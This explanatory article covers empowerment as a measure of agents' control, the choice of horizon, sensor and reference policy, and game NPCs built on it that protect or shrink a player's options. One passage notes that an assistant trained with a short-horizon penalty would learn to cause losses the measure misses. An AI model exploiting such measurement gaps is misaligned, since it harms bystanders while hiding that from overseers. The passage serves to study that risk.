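# Measuring when one agent's actions reduce another agent's control in shared environments

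## How control is measured, and what counts as losing it

When several agents share an environment, one agent's actions can reduce another's control. Suppose a helper robot works for one person, the user, in a building where a bystander is also present. A box blocks one end of the user's corridor. The robot pushes it into the bystander's corridor, where it stops right beside the bystander and blocks their way out. The user now has more options and the bystander has fewer, even though nobody was harmed and the robot may not have known where the bystander was heading.

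The usual measure of that change is empowerment, a quantity from information theory introduced in 2005. It is roughly how much an agent's actions could change what the agent later senses. Computing it requires no knowledge of anyone's goals, which is much of its appeal here. Designers have used it to guide companions and opponents in games, robots that work near people, and simulated assistants.

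An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a robot or a game character. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Most of the experiments use gridworlds, which are simulated floors of square cells where agents move one cell at a time. Agents that learn their policies usually do so through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the agent collects more of a numerical reward.

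### Actions as messages

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, rejected counting an agent's available actions as a measure of its control, because several actions may lead to the same result and one action may lead to different results on different occasions. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, published the same year, they gave the extreme case of an agent that has a hundred actions but no control, because it perceives the same result from all of them.

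Their alternative comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. They treat the environment as a channel, with the agent's action, A, as the message that goes in and the agent's later sensor reading, S, as the message that comes out. An agent has control to the extent that S depends on A.

Mutual information expresses that dependence in bits. Start with uncertainty, which information theorists call entropy and write H. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among k equally likely outcomes has log2 k bits. Now imagine an observer who wants to predict the sensor reading. Before learning which action the agent took, the observer faces an uncertainty H(S). After learning it, some uncertainty H(S | A) remains. The mutual information is the difference:

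I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Suppose an agent has two buttons, left and right, and presses each half the time. If the buttons always work, knowing which one the agent pressed removes all uncertainty about which way it moves, so the mutual information between button and direction is 1 bit. If one press in ten sends the agent the wrong way, the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits. If the agent is equally likely to move left or right whichever button it presses, the mutual information is zero.

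Mutual information also depends on how often the agent takes each action. Someone who always presses left gives the observer nothing to learn, even with two perfectly good buttons. To measure what the agent could do, Klyubin and colleagues therefore take the largest value over all possible ways of distributing probability across the actions:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Shannon called this maximum the channel capacity. The maximising behaviour is used only to score the situation, and Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, stress that it does not model what a person will actually do. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, illustrate this with an agent at the edge of a cliff. Being able to jump adds to the agent's empowerment,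 but an agent that maximises empowerment will not jump, because its options at the bottom are worse.

### One step in a corridor

In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one outcome, empowerment depends only on how many distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. Knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S). This entropy is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, and the action probabilities can always be chosen to make them so. With k distinguishable outcomes, empowerment is therefore log2 k. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the full derivation in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field.

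In a single move on a grid, the agent can step in any of four directions or stay put. It senses only its own position, and a step into a wall or an immovable box leaves it where it was.

| Situation | Distinguishable outcomes | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 |
| Corridor | 3 | 1.58 |
| Corridor with one end blocked | 2 | 1 |
| Agent frozen in place | 1 | 0 |

The agent has five actions in every row. In the corridor, two of them run into walls, so they have the same result as staying put. Klyubin and colleagues found the same range, from 1 to 2.32 bits, when they computed one-step empowerment for every cell of a ten-by-ten maze.

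In the helper example, the user's reading rises from 1 bit to 1.58 bits and the bystander's falls from 1.58 bits to 1. The sum of their readings doesn't change, which matters because some researchers train assistants on that sum.

Because the scale is logarithmic, losing an outcome lowers the reading more when there were few to begin with. Going from five outcomes to four lowers it by 0.32 bits, and going from two to one lowers it by a full bit. That seems about right for describing a loss of control, though the formula gives the same weight to an outcome somebody needs and one nobody would ever use. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when it was high, which is a little evidence that the measure tracks something people feel.

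### How far ahead, and which part of the future

A single step covers only the immediate future. The general definition uses a sequence of n actions and the sensor reading after the last one, where n is the horizon. On an open floor, an agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, or 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 (5.93 bits) in five. There are 3,125 different five-step sequences, so nearly all of them end in the same cell as another sequence.

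The losses that show up depend on the horizon. Suppose the helper's box lands three cells from the bystander instead of right beside them. At a horizon of one step, the bystander's reading does not change. At three steps, the bystander can reach six cells instead of seven, a drop of 0.22 bits. At ten steps, they can reach 13 cells instead of 21, a drop of 0.69 bits. Similarly, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, point out that a wounded game character can often still do everything a healthy one can, so a short horizon gives an unchanged reading even as the character comes closer to death.

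A very long horizon can also hide differences in control. In a maze of a hundred cells, an agent with a hundred steps can get from any cell to any other, and as Salge and colleagues observe, its measured control is then the same everywhere. If a helper forced the bystander into a long detour, the measurement would not change. Salge and Polani call the horizon the central free parameter of the computation. They compare using a short horizon to judging laws only by their restrictions. An environmental rule limits what people may do this year to prevent damage over decades, and a measurement over a few steps would include the limit but not the damage it prevents.

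The other choice is the sensor, meaning which part of the future state counts. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feeling in the hands counts too.

In their gridworld experiments, the measured effect of a box on empowerment depended on whether the agent's sensor included the box. They placed a box on an open floor and computed five-step empowerment around it. When the agent could push the box and the sensor covered both their positions, empowerment ranged from 5.93 bits far away to 7.79 near the box, because different routes to the same cell could leave the box in different places. When they removed the box from the sensor, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. With a box the agent could not push,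 empowerment dipped to 5.86 bits nearby, whether or not the sensor included the box. If someone bolted the pushable box to the floor, an agent in the best-placed cell would therefore lose about 1.9 bits as measured with the fuller sensor, but no agent would lose more than 0.07 bits as measured with the position-only sensor.

A reading that stays level shows only that the agent lost none of the things the investigator chose to count. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, make this choice explicit by writing the sensor as a matrix that selects components of the future state. Adding more components does not always solve the problem. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that senses a record of every action it has taken. Every sequence of actions then leads to a distinguishable result, so the reading is at its maximum in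 all situations, even if the agent is locked in a cell.

### Actual behaviour, and influence over someone else

Taking the maximum over all possible behaviours can require a lot of computation, and it counts options that people may never use. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead use effective empowerment, the same kind of mutual information computed under the policies that the human and the assistant actually follow. Their version relates the human's current action to a state at a randomly drawn later time. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define effective empowerment over a fixed number of steps and then call it simply "empowerment", so that term can refer to either quantity in a paper.

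For the same actions, sensor and horizon, effective empowerment can be far lower than empowerment but never higher, because empowerment is the maximum over possible behaviours, including the actual one. A person in the corridor who picks among the five actions at random has an effective empowerment of 1.37 bits, against the full 1.58. A person who always walks left has an effective empowerment of zero. If the helper blocks the right-hand end, the random walker drops to 0.72 bits and the left-walker stays at zero, so the second person has no measured loss even though an exit has gone. Myers and colleagues regard the focus on actual behaviour as an advantage, because it directs help towards what people actually do. For detecting a loss of freedom, it seems to me a drawback, since a person may value an exit they don't normally use in case they need it one day.

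Both quantities link an agent's actions to its own sensor. Transfer empowerment links one agent's actions to another agent's sensor, and Salge and Polani define it as the potential flow of causal information between the two. Suppose the bystander is about to step towards the open end of the corridor, and the helper can either push the box in first or leave it. The helper's two options lead to different positions for the bystander, so the transfer empowerment from helper to bystander is 1 bit, whether or not the helper ever touches the box. A high value therefore means that one agent can interfere with or assist the other, but it is not evidence that anyone has lost control. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (2022) uses a different definition, measuring the flow from one agent's action to the other's next action, so the influence has to pass through the second agent's own decision.

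### Computing the number

In a deterministic gridworld, a program can list the action sequences and count the distinct outcomes. When outcomes are noisy, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which searches for the distribution over actions that achieves the channel capacity. It starts by giving every action the same probability, then scores each action by how far its outcomes differ from the average outcome over all actions. It multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its score and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The average score is the current estimate of empowerment, and the algorithm repeats these steps until the estimate settles.

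The corridor example shows why this works. With all five actions equally likely, the estimate is 1.37 bits, the same as the random walker's. Moving left and moving right each have a distinct result, so they score high, while the three actions that leave the agent in place share a result and score low. After one round, left and right each have a probability of one third, the other three actions share the remaining third, and the estimate is 1.58 bits, the exact answer.

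The reading is hard to compute because the number of action sequences grows so quickly. With five actions, each extra step multiplies it by five, giving 3,125 sequences for five steps and nearly ten million for ten. Salge and colleagues describe a method that keeps only the sequences that contribute most to the reading and extends those. Another method computes the reading from a random sample of sequences, but Salge and Polani warn that this works only in discrete, deterministic systems whose outcomes do not spread out too much. For continuous systems, Shah and colleagues approximate the agent's effect on the future as a linear channel with Gaussian noise, whose capacity can be found quickly with a known procedure.

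Such shortcuts can change what is measured. Yang and colleagues define effective empowerment over a whole sequence of actions, under the policies the agents follow. Their estimation algorithm fixes only the first action, simulates random moves by every agent for the remaining steps, and compares where the agent ends up. It therefore measures the influence of one action amid random behaviour, which is narrower than the definition.

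### From a low reading to a loss

A low empowerment value is not enough to identify its cause. A bystander may have 1 bit of empowerment because an architect designed the corridor with one exit or because a helper put a box there. Noise can also lower the value, and Salge and Polani note that it does so in the same way whether the uncertainty comes from a random environment, another agent's unpredictable behaviour or a poorly trained model of the world. If the cause is a poorly trained model, the "loss" would exist only in the investigator's model. Shah and colleagues treat other agents' actions themselves as noise on an agent's own channel.

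To attribute a loss of control to an agent, an investigator has to compare the agent's actual policy with a reference policy, another way it could have behaved in the same environment. The reference policy might be to do nothing or to act at random. Disempowerment is the bystander's measured control under the reference policy minus its measured control under the actual policy. Yang and colleagues compute it by averaging the bystander's measured control over whole episodes. A negative value means the agent's behaviour increased the bystander's control.

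The choice of reference policy can change whether the bystander counts as having lost control, and how much. Compared with an idle helper, the bystander in the corridor loses 0.58 bits. If the reference is instead a helper that moves at random and pushes the box into the corridor half the time, the bystander's average reading under that reference is 1.29 bits, and the measured loss shrinks to 0.29. In the reverse case, the box already stands beside the bystander, and the helper could clear it but leaves it alone. The bystander then loses nothing relative to an idle helper, but loses 0.29 bits through neglect alone relative to a random helper that would have cleared the box half the time. I don't think the mathematics can settle which answer is right, because that depends on what the helper owed the bystander. Investigators make an assumption about that obligation when they choose a reference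 policy, even if they choose it for convenience.

Older work on side effects also made comparisons with a reference, and some of it relied on reachability, meaning whether a state can still come about at all. Yang and colleagues argue that reachability misses a kind of loss that empowerment detects. Suppose a helper carries the bystander to every room in a building on the helper's own schedule. Every room remains reachable, but the bystander's actions don't affect which room comes next, so their empowerment is zero.

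Detecting a loss of control and training an agent not to cause one are separate problems. Detection requires the agent's policy, a reference policy, and a sensor and horizon that cover any control the bystander might lose. Yang and colleagues take this approach, leaving the bystander's empowerment out of their assistant's reward. Training against the loss puts the measurement inside the reward. The designer must then decide how to weigh the bystander's control against the user's, and training will favour any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that causes losses the measurement misses. A three-step horizon might be adequate for checking a helper that was trained without it. If the same horizon is used to compute the penalty during training, placing a box four cells from the bystander incurs no penalty, and training will tend to produce a helper that puts the box there whenever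 doing so benefits the user.

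## Game companions that protect a player's options

An agent can also use the measurement without any training, by computing it each turn and taking the action that scores best. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) describes a companion built this way for a small dungeon game. A companion is a non-player character (NPC), controlled by the game's software, that is meant to help the player. Designers usually script its behaviour for the situations they foresee, and the script fails when a player does something unexpected or when the game generates its own levels.

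Guckelsberger and colleagues controlled the companion with a single formula instead of a script or goals. They hoped the formula would make it keep the player alive, help without getting in the way, and look after itself so that it could keep helping.

The formula doesn't mention the player's goal either, which in this game is to get through the rooms to an exit. It relies on the assumption that players with more control are better placed to get whatever they want. In *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) concede that someone could define a win condition that conflicts with empowerment, but they argue that progress in a game usually increases the player's empowerment.

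### One score from three readings

The player moves first, then the companion, then the enemies. On its turn a character can move one cell, shoot in the direction it faces, or idle, and it dies when its health points run out. The companion gives each of its possible actions a score:

Score = 0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment

It then takes the action with the highest score. This weighted sum is the coupled empowerment.

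| Term | Weight | Whose actions, whose sensor | Effect on the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's empowerment | 0.5 | Player's actions, player's sensor | Protects the player and keeps out of the way |
| Transfer empowerment | 0.3 | Companion's actions, player's sensor | Stays where it can affect the player |
| Companion's empowerment | 0.2 | Companion's actions, companion's sensor | Avoids death and tight spots |

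To score an action, the companion simulates it and the enemies' response, which it can predict because enemies always shoot at or chase the nearest character on the other side. It then computes the player's empowerment in the resulting state, at the start of the player's next turn. Next, it simulates every move the player might make and averages its own empowerment and the transfer empowerment over the results, treating all the moves as equally likely. All three values use a horizon of two, or two further turns for the agent whose influence is being measured.

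The player's sensor covers the player's own position, orientation and health, any characters within two cells, and whether the game is running, won or lost. The companion's sensor covers the same things for the companion, except the state of the game. Neither sensor includes the other character's health. A companion that maximised only its own empowerment would therefore be purely selfish, so any concern for the player has to come from the other two terms.

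With these weights, one bit of the player's empowerment counts as much as two and a half bits of the companion's. Since the scale is logarithmic, an action that doubles the number of outcomes open to the player is worth taking even if it cuts the companion's outcomes to a fifth, as long as the transfer empowerment stays the same.

Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues introduced the idea earlier in 2016, in *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, for software that makes art or music with people. That version added another agent's empowerment to the acting agent's own, with no transfer term. Subtracting the other agent's empowerment instead made the acting agent hostile rather than helpful.

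The earlier paper makes predictions about existing systems but contains no experiment. A marimba-playing robot could support a pianist by playing phrases that leave room for many replies. A drawing program could obstruct its user by offering only thick brushes, or by showing the canvas in grey. With a grey canvas, the user's colours would all still work, but the user could no longer tell many of them apart, so the loss of control would come entirely from what the user can see.

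Guckelsberger and colleagues also point out that a restriction can benefit someone in the long run, as when a painting teacher prescribes a technique so that students master it. A calculation with a two-turn horizon would leave out that mastery.

### Guarding, following and keeping out of the way

In the first scenario of the companion study, an enemy is about to shoot the player and the companion is facing the enemy. The companion shoots the enemy, and would do so even if the enemy posed no threat to the companion. A dead player has zero empowerment, so letting the enemy kill the player would reduce the player's empowerment term to zero. Any positive weight on that term was enough to make the companion save the player.

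Guckelsberger and colleagues also mapped how the player's empowerment varied with the companion's position. Empowerment was highest when the companion faced the enemy at close range or stood in the line of fire to block the shot. It was lower when the companion faced the player, because the companion could then shoot the player.

The second scenario has two rooms joined by a narrow corridor, and the player walks from one to the other. The companion's own empowerment is low in the corridor, where it can't move north or south, and if that were the only term, it would settle in the middle of the first room. The transfer term makes it follow the player, because a companion left behind can no longer affect what the player senses. At the default weights, that loss of transfer empowerment outweighs the drop in the companion's own empowerment in the corridor.

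The transfer term does not always favour physical closeness. A companion that could unlock doors from a distant terminal might have the most influence over the player by staying there. The transfer term counts harmful influence as well as helpful, so it only keeps the companion where it can affect the player. What the companion does there depends on the player's term.

In the third scenario, the companion has to stay close without blocking the player. When it stands directly in front of, behind or beside the player, each character blocks one of the other's moves, so the terms for the two characters' own options push them apart. The transfer term pulls them back together. The companion therefore prefers the cells diagonal to the player, where it is close but neither blocks the other, and from there it either goes ahead or follows.

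The score contains no rule against blocking, though, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a loss of the player's options. If stepping into the player's path reduced the player's empowerment by 0.5 bits and raised the transfer empowerment by 1 bit, the score would rise by 0.05 and the companion would step in.

### Wounds that did not register

In the first scenario, the companion rescued the player only if its horizon was greater than the player's remaining health points. With a horizon of two, it saved a player who had one health point left but did nothing for a healthier player under fire. A wounded player could still move and shoot normally, so the player's measured control dropped only when death came within the horizon.

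A longer horizon would solve this but require much more computation. To protect a player with five health points, the companion would need a horizon of six steps instead of two. With six possible actions (four moves, a shot and idling), that means 46,656 action sequences instead of 36. Guckelsberger and colleagues also suspected that a companion looking that far ahead would be overcautious.

They instead made actions less reliable as health falls, a change they call health-performance consistency. Let γ be the character's current health divided by its maximum health. An action has its usual effect with probability γ, and with probability 1 − γ the result is the same as if the character had idled. The effect is easy to compute for a character with three health points in a corridor, who can step left, step right or stay put:

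| Health points | One-step empowerment before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 1.58 bits | 0.82 bits |
| 1 | 1.58 bits | 0.37 bits |
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Every hit the player takes now lowers their measured control, even at a horizon of one. In the dungeon, the repaired companion could identify positions and shots that would prevent a wound, and it began protecting the player from injury as well as death.

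As a side effect, the repair can make a fatal hit count for less than an earlier one. In the corridor, the first hit reduces the player's measured control by 0.76 bits and the fatal hit by only 0.37, because a badly wounded character has little measured control left to lose. A companion using this measure therefore gains less by saving a player who is about to die than by protecting a healthy one from a minor injury. The size of the effect depends on the layout and the horizon, but the repair itself causes it, since the fatal hit previously accounted for the entire loss.

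If a wounded player's controls in fact work perfectly, the repaired reading understates what the player can do now. The repair adds a fictional weakness to represent a danger beyond the horizon. That is reasonable for steering a companion, but an investigator who used the same reading to detect losses of control would report a loss of movement that had not happened.

Guckelsberger and colleagues, both in the original paper and in their 2018 follow-up on hostile characters, regard the repair as a shortcut that a long enough horizon would make unnecessary. Faster computation would help reach such a horizon. The tree search in Salge and colleagues runs more simulations from opening moves that have already led to new outcomes, so it is more likely to find, for example, the few sequences that cross a bridge. But the search assumes that each action has one certain outcome, and health-performance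 consistency makes outcomes uncertain, so a designer could not simply combine the two.

### Running away from the player

A second fault appeared in the third scenario. The companion sometimes fled from the player it was supposed to help, or stayed out of the player's line of fire. It had no model of what the player was likely to do, so it treated the player as equally likely to shoot it or step to the left.

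Suppose the player has six possible actions, one of which is to kill the companion, and the companion would have 3 bits of empowerment after any of the other five. The average over all six is 2.5 bits. Stepping out of the line of fire raises the average to 3 bits, which adds 0.1 to the score after weighting. That can change the companion's choice when the other terms are nearly equal.

The repair was a trust rule. Before averaging over the player's actions, the companion strikes out any action that meets all of these conditions:

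- the companion's empowerment is above zero before the player acts;
- the action leads to a state where the companion's empowerment is zero;
- the probability of that result is above a threshold, τ.

In the example, the companion excludes the fatal shot, so the average over the remaining five actions is 3 bits and it has no reason to move away. The threshold keeps actions that are unlikely to be fatal but might greatly benefit the player. The companion compares its empowerment just before and just after the player's move so that it doesn't attribute a death caused by an enemy to the player.

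The trust rule applies only when a single action by the player could kill the companion, so the companion still considers a shot that would only wound it as likely as any other move. The rule also changes only the forecast of the player's next action, not the empowerment calculation for later turns. Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted to extend it to both cases, either by making the player's actions more probable the more they raise empowerment, or by learning from play what the player tends to do. In their 2018 follow-up, they still treated all the player's actions as equally likely, and proposed modelling the player as someone who also seeks empowerment.

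They consider some such assumption about the player, unlike the health repair, strictly necessary for supportive behaviour. A longer horizon would not remove the problem, since it would only give the imaginary hostile player more turns. The problem matters beyond games, because any measurement of one agent's control in a shared world depends on what the investigator expects the other agents to do. Treating every action as equally likely makes a person standing next to an armed friend appear to have lost control, but if the investigator assumes trust, the measurement will miss the danger from a friend who intends to shoot.

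### When both are in danger

In the last scenario, one enemy is about to kill the companion while another is about to shoot the player. If the player would survive the shot, the companion escapes danger first and lets the player take the hit. It then kills the player's attacker before it can fire a fatal shot, and finally deals with its own attacker. If the player has only one health point left, the companion saves the player and dies.

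The switch results from the weights. If the companion died, it would lose its own term and the transfer term, since a dead companion can't influence anyone. A wound to the player removes only part of the player's term, so the companion saves itself. The player's death would remove all of that term and the transfer term too, because a dead player senses nothing the companion could change. The transfer term is then lost whichever of them dies, so the companion chooses between half the player's empowerment and a fifth of its own. It saves the player if their empowerment values are similar.

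By the same arithmetic, a companion would let the player die if its own reading were more than two and a half times the player's. The health repair makes this more likely because it lowers the player's reading when the player is one hit from death. Whether the companion sacrifices itself therefore depends on the state of both characters, and a designer who wanted it to do so every time would have to add a rule.

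Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the companion compares actions by the player's empowerment first and uses the other two terms only to break ties. They also suggest that designers who need predictable behaviour could forbid certain actions.

### How far the evidence goes

The study shows that one formula can produce several sensible behaviours that nobody scripted, but it is much weaker evidence that the formula helps players. Guckelsberger and colleagues built each scenario to test a particular duty, watched what the companion did, and revised the formula when the companion misbehaved. They did not test the game with human players or compare the companion with any other kind.

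They also found the weights by experiment. The default transfer weight, 0.3, was the lowest at which the companion followed the player through the corridor. They warn that the same weights might not work in another game.

In CORDIS's *Games that auto-create content, including non-player character behaviour*, a 2020 summary of an EU-funded project, Salge says that the companion would adapt when the team changed the game's rules. The 2016 paper kept the rules fixed in its scenarios and lists changing them as future work. Guckelsberger's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames*, describes the work on the companion and its hostile counterpart as "two qualitative, observational vignette studies". The thesis also analyses what people said while playing a game, as part of a separate study on predicting players' experience.

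*A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, a later master's thesis at Aalto University that Guckelsberger advised, tested the coupled rule in 39,240 runs on 120 maps with varying game rules. The player was a program using Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by simulating many possible continuations. It shared the game with characters that used three settings of the coupled rule. Supportive behaviour did not emerge, but the setting meant to be hostile lowered the player's score compared with a character that acted at random.

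This is the best evidence so far on whether coupled empowerment helps a player, and it counts against the companion. Other weights, a longer horizon or a human player might still give a better result. But hindering is plausibly easier than helping, because removing options will often take away one the player needed, while adding options raises the score only if the player has a use for them, and the formula doesn't account for which options are useful.

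## Game opponents that shrink a player's options

Changing one sign turns the companion's rule into a rule for an enemy. In 2018, Guckelsberger and colleagues gave the player's empowerment a negative weight, so a non-player character in the same dungeon game scored its actions like this:

Score = 0.5 × opponent's empowerment − 0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.1 × transfer empowerment

This opponent values a one-bit reduction in the player's options as much as a one-bit increase in its own. The transfer term, which runs from the opponent's actions to the player's sensor, stays positive. The opponent can reduce the player's options only if it can affect the player, so it has the same reason as a companion to stay within range.

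Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted more varied opponents than the usual search methods produce. A program that searches only for a way to beat the player tends to be blunt, and many games need a villain who is interesting to play against. The researchers' rule includes neither winning nor the player's aim of reaching a goal tile.

By default, both characters can only move or idle. They have two health points each and sense other characters within three cells. Their sensors otherwise match those in the companion study. The horizon is three steps. As in the companion study, a wounded character's actions fail more often. The experimenters controlled the player themselves and watched the opponent.

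### Cautious and reckless predators

In the first experiment, a wall with a narrow gap at each end divides an arena in two. The opponent starts in the upper half and the player in the lower. The opponent's own empowerment is highest in the open middle of its half and especially low in the gaps, while the transfer term draws the opponent towards the player.

Given a ranged attack and the default weights, the opponent stayed in its own half and killed the player with two shots if the player entered. Guckelsberger and colleagues call this opponent an "opportunist". They then cut the weight on the opponent's own empowerment to 0.1 and set the weight on the player's to −1, which produced a "daredevil" that chased the player and shot it.

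The ratios between the weights explain the difference. At the default setting, a bit of transfer empowerment counts only a fifth as much as a bit of the opponent's own empowerment, too little to make up for what the opponent loses by squeezing through a gap. At the reckless setting, the two count equally, and taking one bit from the player makes up for the opponent losing up to ten of its own. When the player had a ranged attack too, the opponent began to dodge and keep its distance, because being shot would lower its own empowerment.

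### Lava

In the second experiment, both characters are on a platform surrounded by lava, and each now has four health points. A character loses one health point for every time step it stands in the lava.

With only the default actions, the opponent walked up to the player and blocked its movement. Two characters standing face to face on open ground block each other about equally, so at equal weights their losses of options roughly cancel out. The small transfer term is probably why the opponent still moves in close. Because the scale is logarithmic, blocking also has the most effect on a player who already has few options.

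When the opponent could also push, it pushed the player into the lava and then blocked every route the player tried back to the platform. The push alone would have taken away some of the player's health. Blocking the way back removed the action sequences that ended with the player alive on solid ground, which made up most of the player's remaining control.

Two more variations changed what the opponent had to protect. In one, the opponent could fly and shoot, while the player could only fight at close range on the ground. The opponent escaped over the lava when the player attacked, then came back to shoot once the player turned away. In the other, both characters could push and fight, and a tile in the middle of the platform restored health. When the opponent was close to death, it took the tile, pushing the player off if necessary. Any agent protecting its own control might do the same,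 so the player can lose access to something useful even when the other agent doesn't consider that loss.

### Turrets

In the third experiment, the player walks along a corridor covered by three turrets, while the opponent stands in a separate area beside the triggers that fire them. The opponent's own empowerment does not help it choose a trigger, because its sensor does not include the player's health. The transfer term does help, because an arrow that hits the player changes what the player senses. Guckelsberger and colleagues mapped this term and found that it peaked on and around the trigger for whichever turret could hit the player at that moment.

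The opponent fired the correct turrets as the player passed. While the player was between turrets, the opponent waited between the triggers, where it could strike soonest. Near the goal, where the corridor opens towards the opponent's area, it left the triggers to shoot the player directly, at the risk of being shot itself. When it had one health point instead of two, it stayed where it was and shot from a distance.

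### Why the opponent healed its victim

In one version of the lava arena, the opponent could also restore one of the player's health points per time step. It still pushed the player into the lava, but when the player was nearly dead, the opponent started healing it. This kept the player alive with too little health to get back to the platform.

All three terms contribute to this. The player's term favours death only slightly over captivity, because a dead player has zero empowerment and a player who cannot reach the platform alive already has almost none.

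The other two terms favour keeping the player alive. A dead player senses nothing, so the transfer empowerment falls to zero. The opponent's own empowerment probably falls too, because its sensor includes nearby characters. It can push a living player to different cells, and when the player is about to die, its choice to heal determines whether there will still be a player to sense. At full health, healing would change nothing the opponent could sense, which is consistent with its having waited.

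The numbers below are invented to show how the terms add up. In this example, the opponent's own empowerment is 0.6 bits higher when a living player is nearby.

| | Player free | Player captive in the lava | Player dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's empowerment | 4.0 bits | 4.0 bits | 3.4 bits |
| Player's empowerment | 4.0 bits | 0.4 bits | 0 bits |
| Transfer empowerment | 1.0 bit | 1.0 bit | 0 bits |
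| Score at the default weights | 0.10 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Score with own weight cut to 0.1 | −1.50 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

At the default weights, captivity scores best. Killing the player would raise the opponent's score by 0.2 through the player's term but lower it by 0.3 through the opponent's own term and 0.1 through the transfer term. If the weight on the opponent's own empowerment is only 0.1, the loss through that term shrinks to 0.06 and the player's death scores best. Guckelsberger and colleagues likewise found that when they reduced this weight in the game, the opponent let the player die.

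That switch also suggests that the captive's empowerment was slightly above zero. If it had been zero, killing the player would not have reduced it further, so lowering the weight on the opponent's own empowerment would not have made the opponent prefer killing. An opponent that cared only about reducing the player's control would therefore have killed the player. This one kept the player captive because it also valued its own control, and a captive gave it something to control.

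### What the player's reading registers

The opponent blocked the player, held them captive and attacked them remotely, although its rule specified none of these behaviours. It chose them because each reduced the range of outcomes the player could bring about. The same calculation covered both standing in the player's way and firing a turret from another room. This is good evidence that a drop in empowerment can reveal kinds of interference an investigator did not list in advance.

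Injury is a partial exception because the designers had already linked health to ability through the repair, in effect making wounds count in the measure.

The experiments also test only whether low readings indicate a loss of control. The opponent searches for situations with low readings, and the ones it found were recognisable losses of control. It gains nothing from causing a loss that leaves the reading unchanged, so the study does not show how many losses the measure misses.

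Even a large drop in measured control doesn't show what happened to the player. Death and complete captivity both reduce the measure to zero, because in both cases nothing the player does makes a difference it can sense. A captive might be released later, but the measure doesn't include a release beyond the horizon.

Whether a trapped player's reading falls to zero depends on small details of the sensor. In this game, a character that walks into an obstacle turns to face it, so a healthy player sealed in a single cell can still end up facing any of four directions, which gives 2 bits. On an open floor, the same player could reach 52 combinations of position and orientation in three steps, or 5.7 bits. If the designers removed orientation from the sensor, the trapped player's reading would drop to zero, the same as a dead player's.

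The health repair can also make weakness look like confinement. A player with one of four health points fails at three actions in four. On open floor with nobody near, it has a one-step reading of 0.5 bits instead of 2.32. A healthy player in a corridor blocked on three sides has a reading of 1 bit if only position counts, so the wounded player looks more confined even though it is free to go anywhere.

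Healing causes a different problem, which comes from the choice of comparison. In the example above, healing raises the player's empowerment from zero to 0.4 bits. If an investigator compares each healing action with doing nothing at that moment, the captor therefore appears to be helping, just as a medic treating a casualty would. The comparison has to start before the push, or the captor gets credit for relieving a situation it created. If the opponent had idled throughout the episode, the player would have stayed on the platform with 4 bits, so comparing the whole episode with that baseline shows the loss.

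The number of options also doesn't show how much the lost ones mattered. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) tested this more directly by training an adversary to delete actions from a player's list before the player chose. In one game, a prey with five actions tries to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid while a predator tries to intercept it. The prey learned to play under each kind of deletion.

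| Actions deleted | Prey's average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| "Up", in every situation | 0.71 |
| Each action at random, with probability 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Chosen by the trained adversary for each situation | −0.58 |

Removing "up" everywhere did the prey no measurable harm, because it found other routes. The adversary did much more harm because it removed whichever action mattered most in the prey's current position. On an open floor, losing any one of five moves lowers one-step empowerment by 0.32 bits, whether the move was superfluous or the only escape. Measuring empowerment over a longer horizon would help distinguish these cases if the horizon extended to the capture and capture ended the prey's options. In Kujur's other grid game, where two players compete to collect resources, removing "up" improved the affected player's result.

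Kujur proposes weighting each decision by how often the player reaches it and by how much worse the forced action is than the best one. This measure correlated with the player's reward at 0.81, slightly better than the 0.77 for a version that ignored how much worse the forced action was. However, calculating the measure requires knowing what the player is trying to achieve, while calculating empowerment does not.

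### A random player and a handful of scenes

Like the companion, the opponent expects the player to act at random. In the flying scenario, it considered the player as likely to follow it into the lava as to stay on the platform. The opponent protects itself but doesn't expect the player to do the same. Guckelsberger and colleagues call this a weakness. They prefer to model the player as seeking its own empowerment rather than trying to reduce the opponent's, because people often avoid enemies unless the game rewards fighting them. They hope to eventually infer the player's actual goals.

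The computation is exhaustive, which limits it to small games. With five actions and a horizon of three, the opponent must examine 3,750 action sequences for a single decision, before it considers what the other character might do in between. Guckelsberger and colleagues chose exhaustive computation because they wanted to see small differences between the terms, and they suggest sampling and neural-network approximations for larger games.

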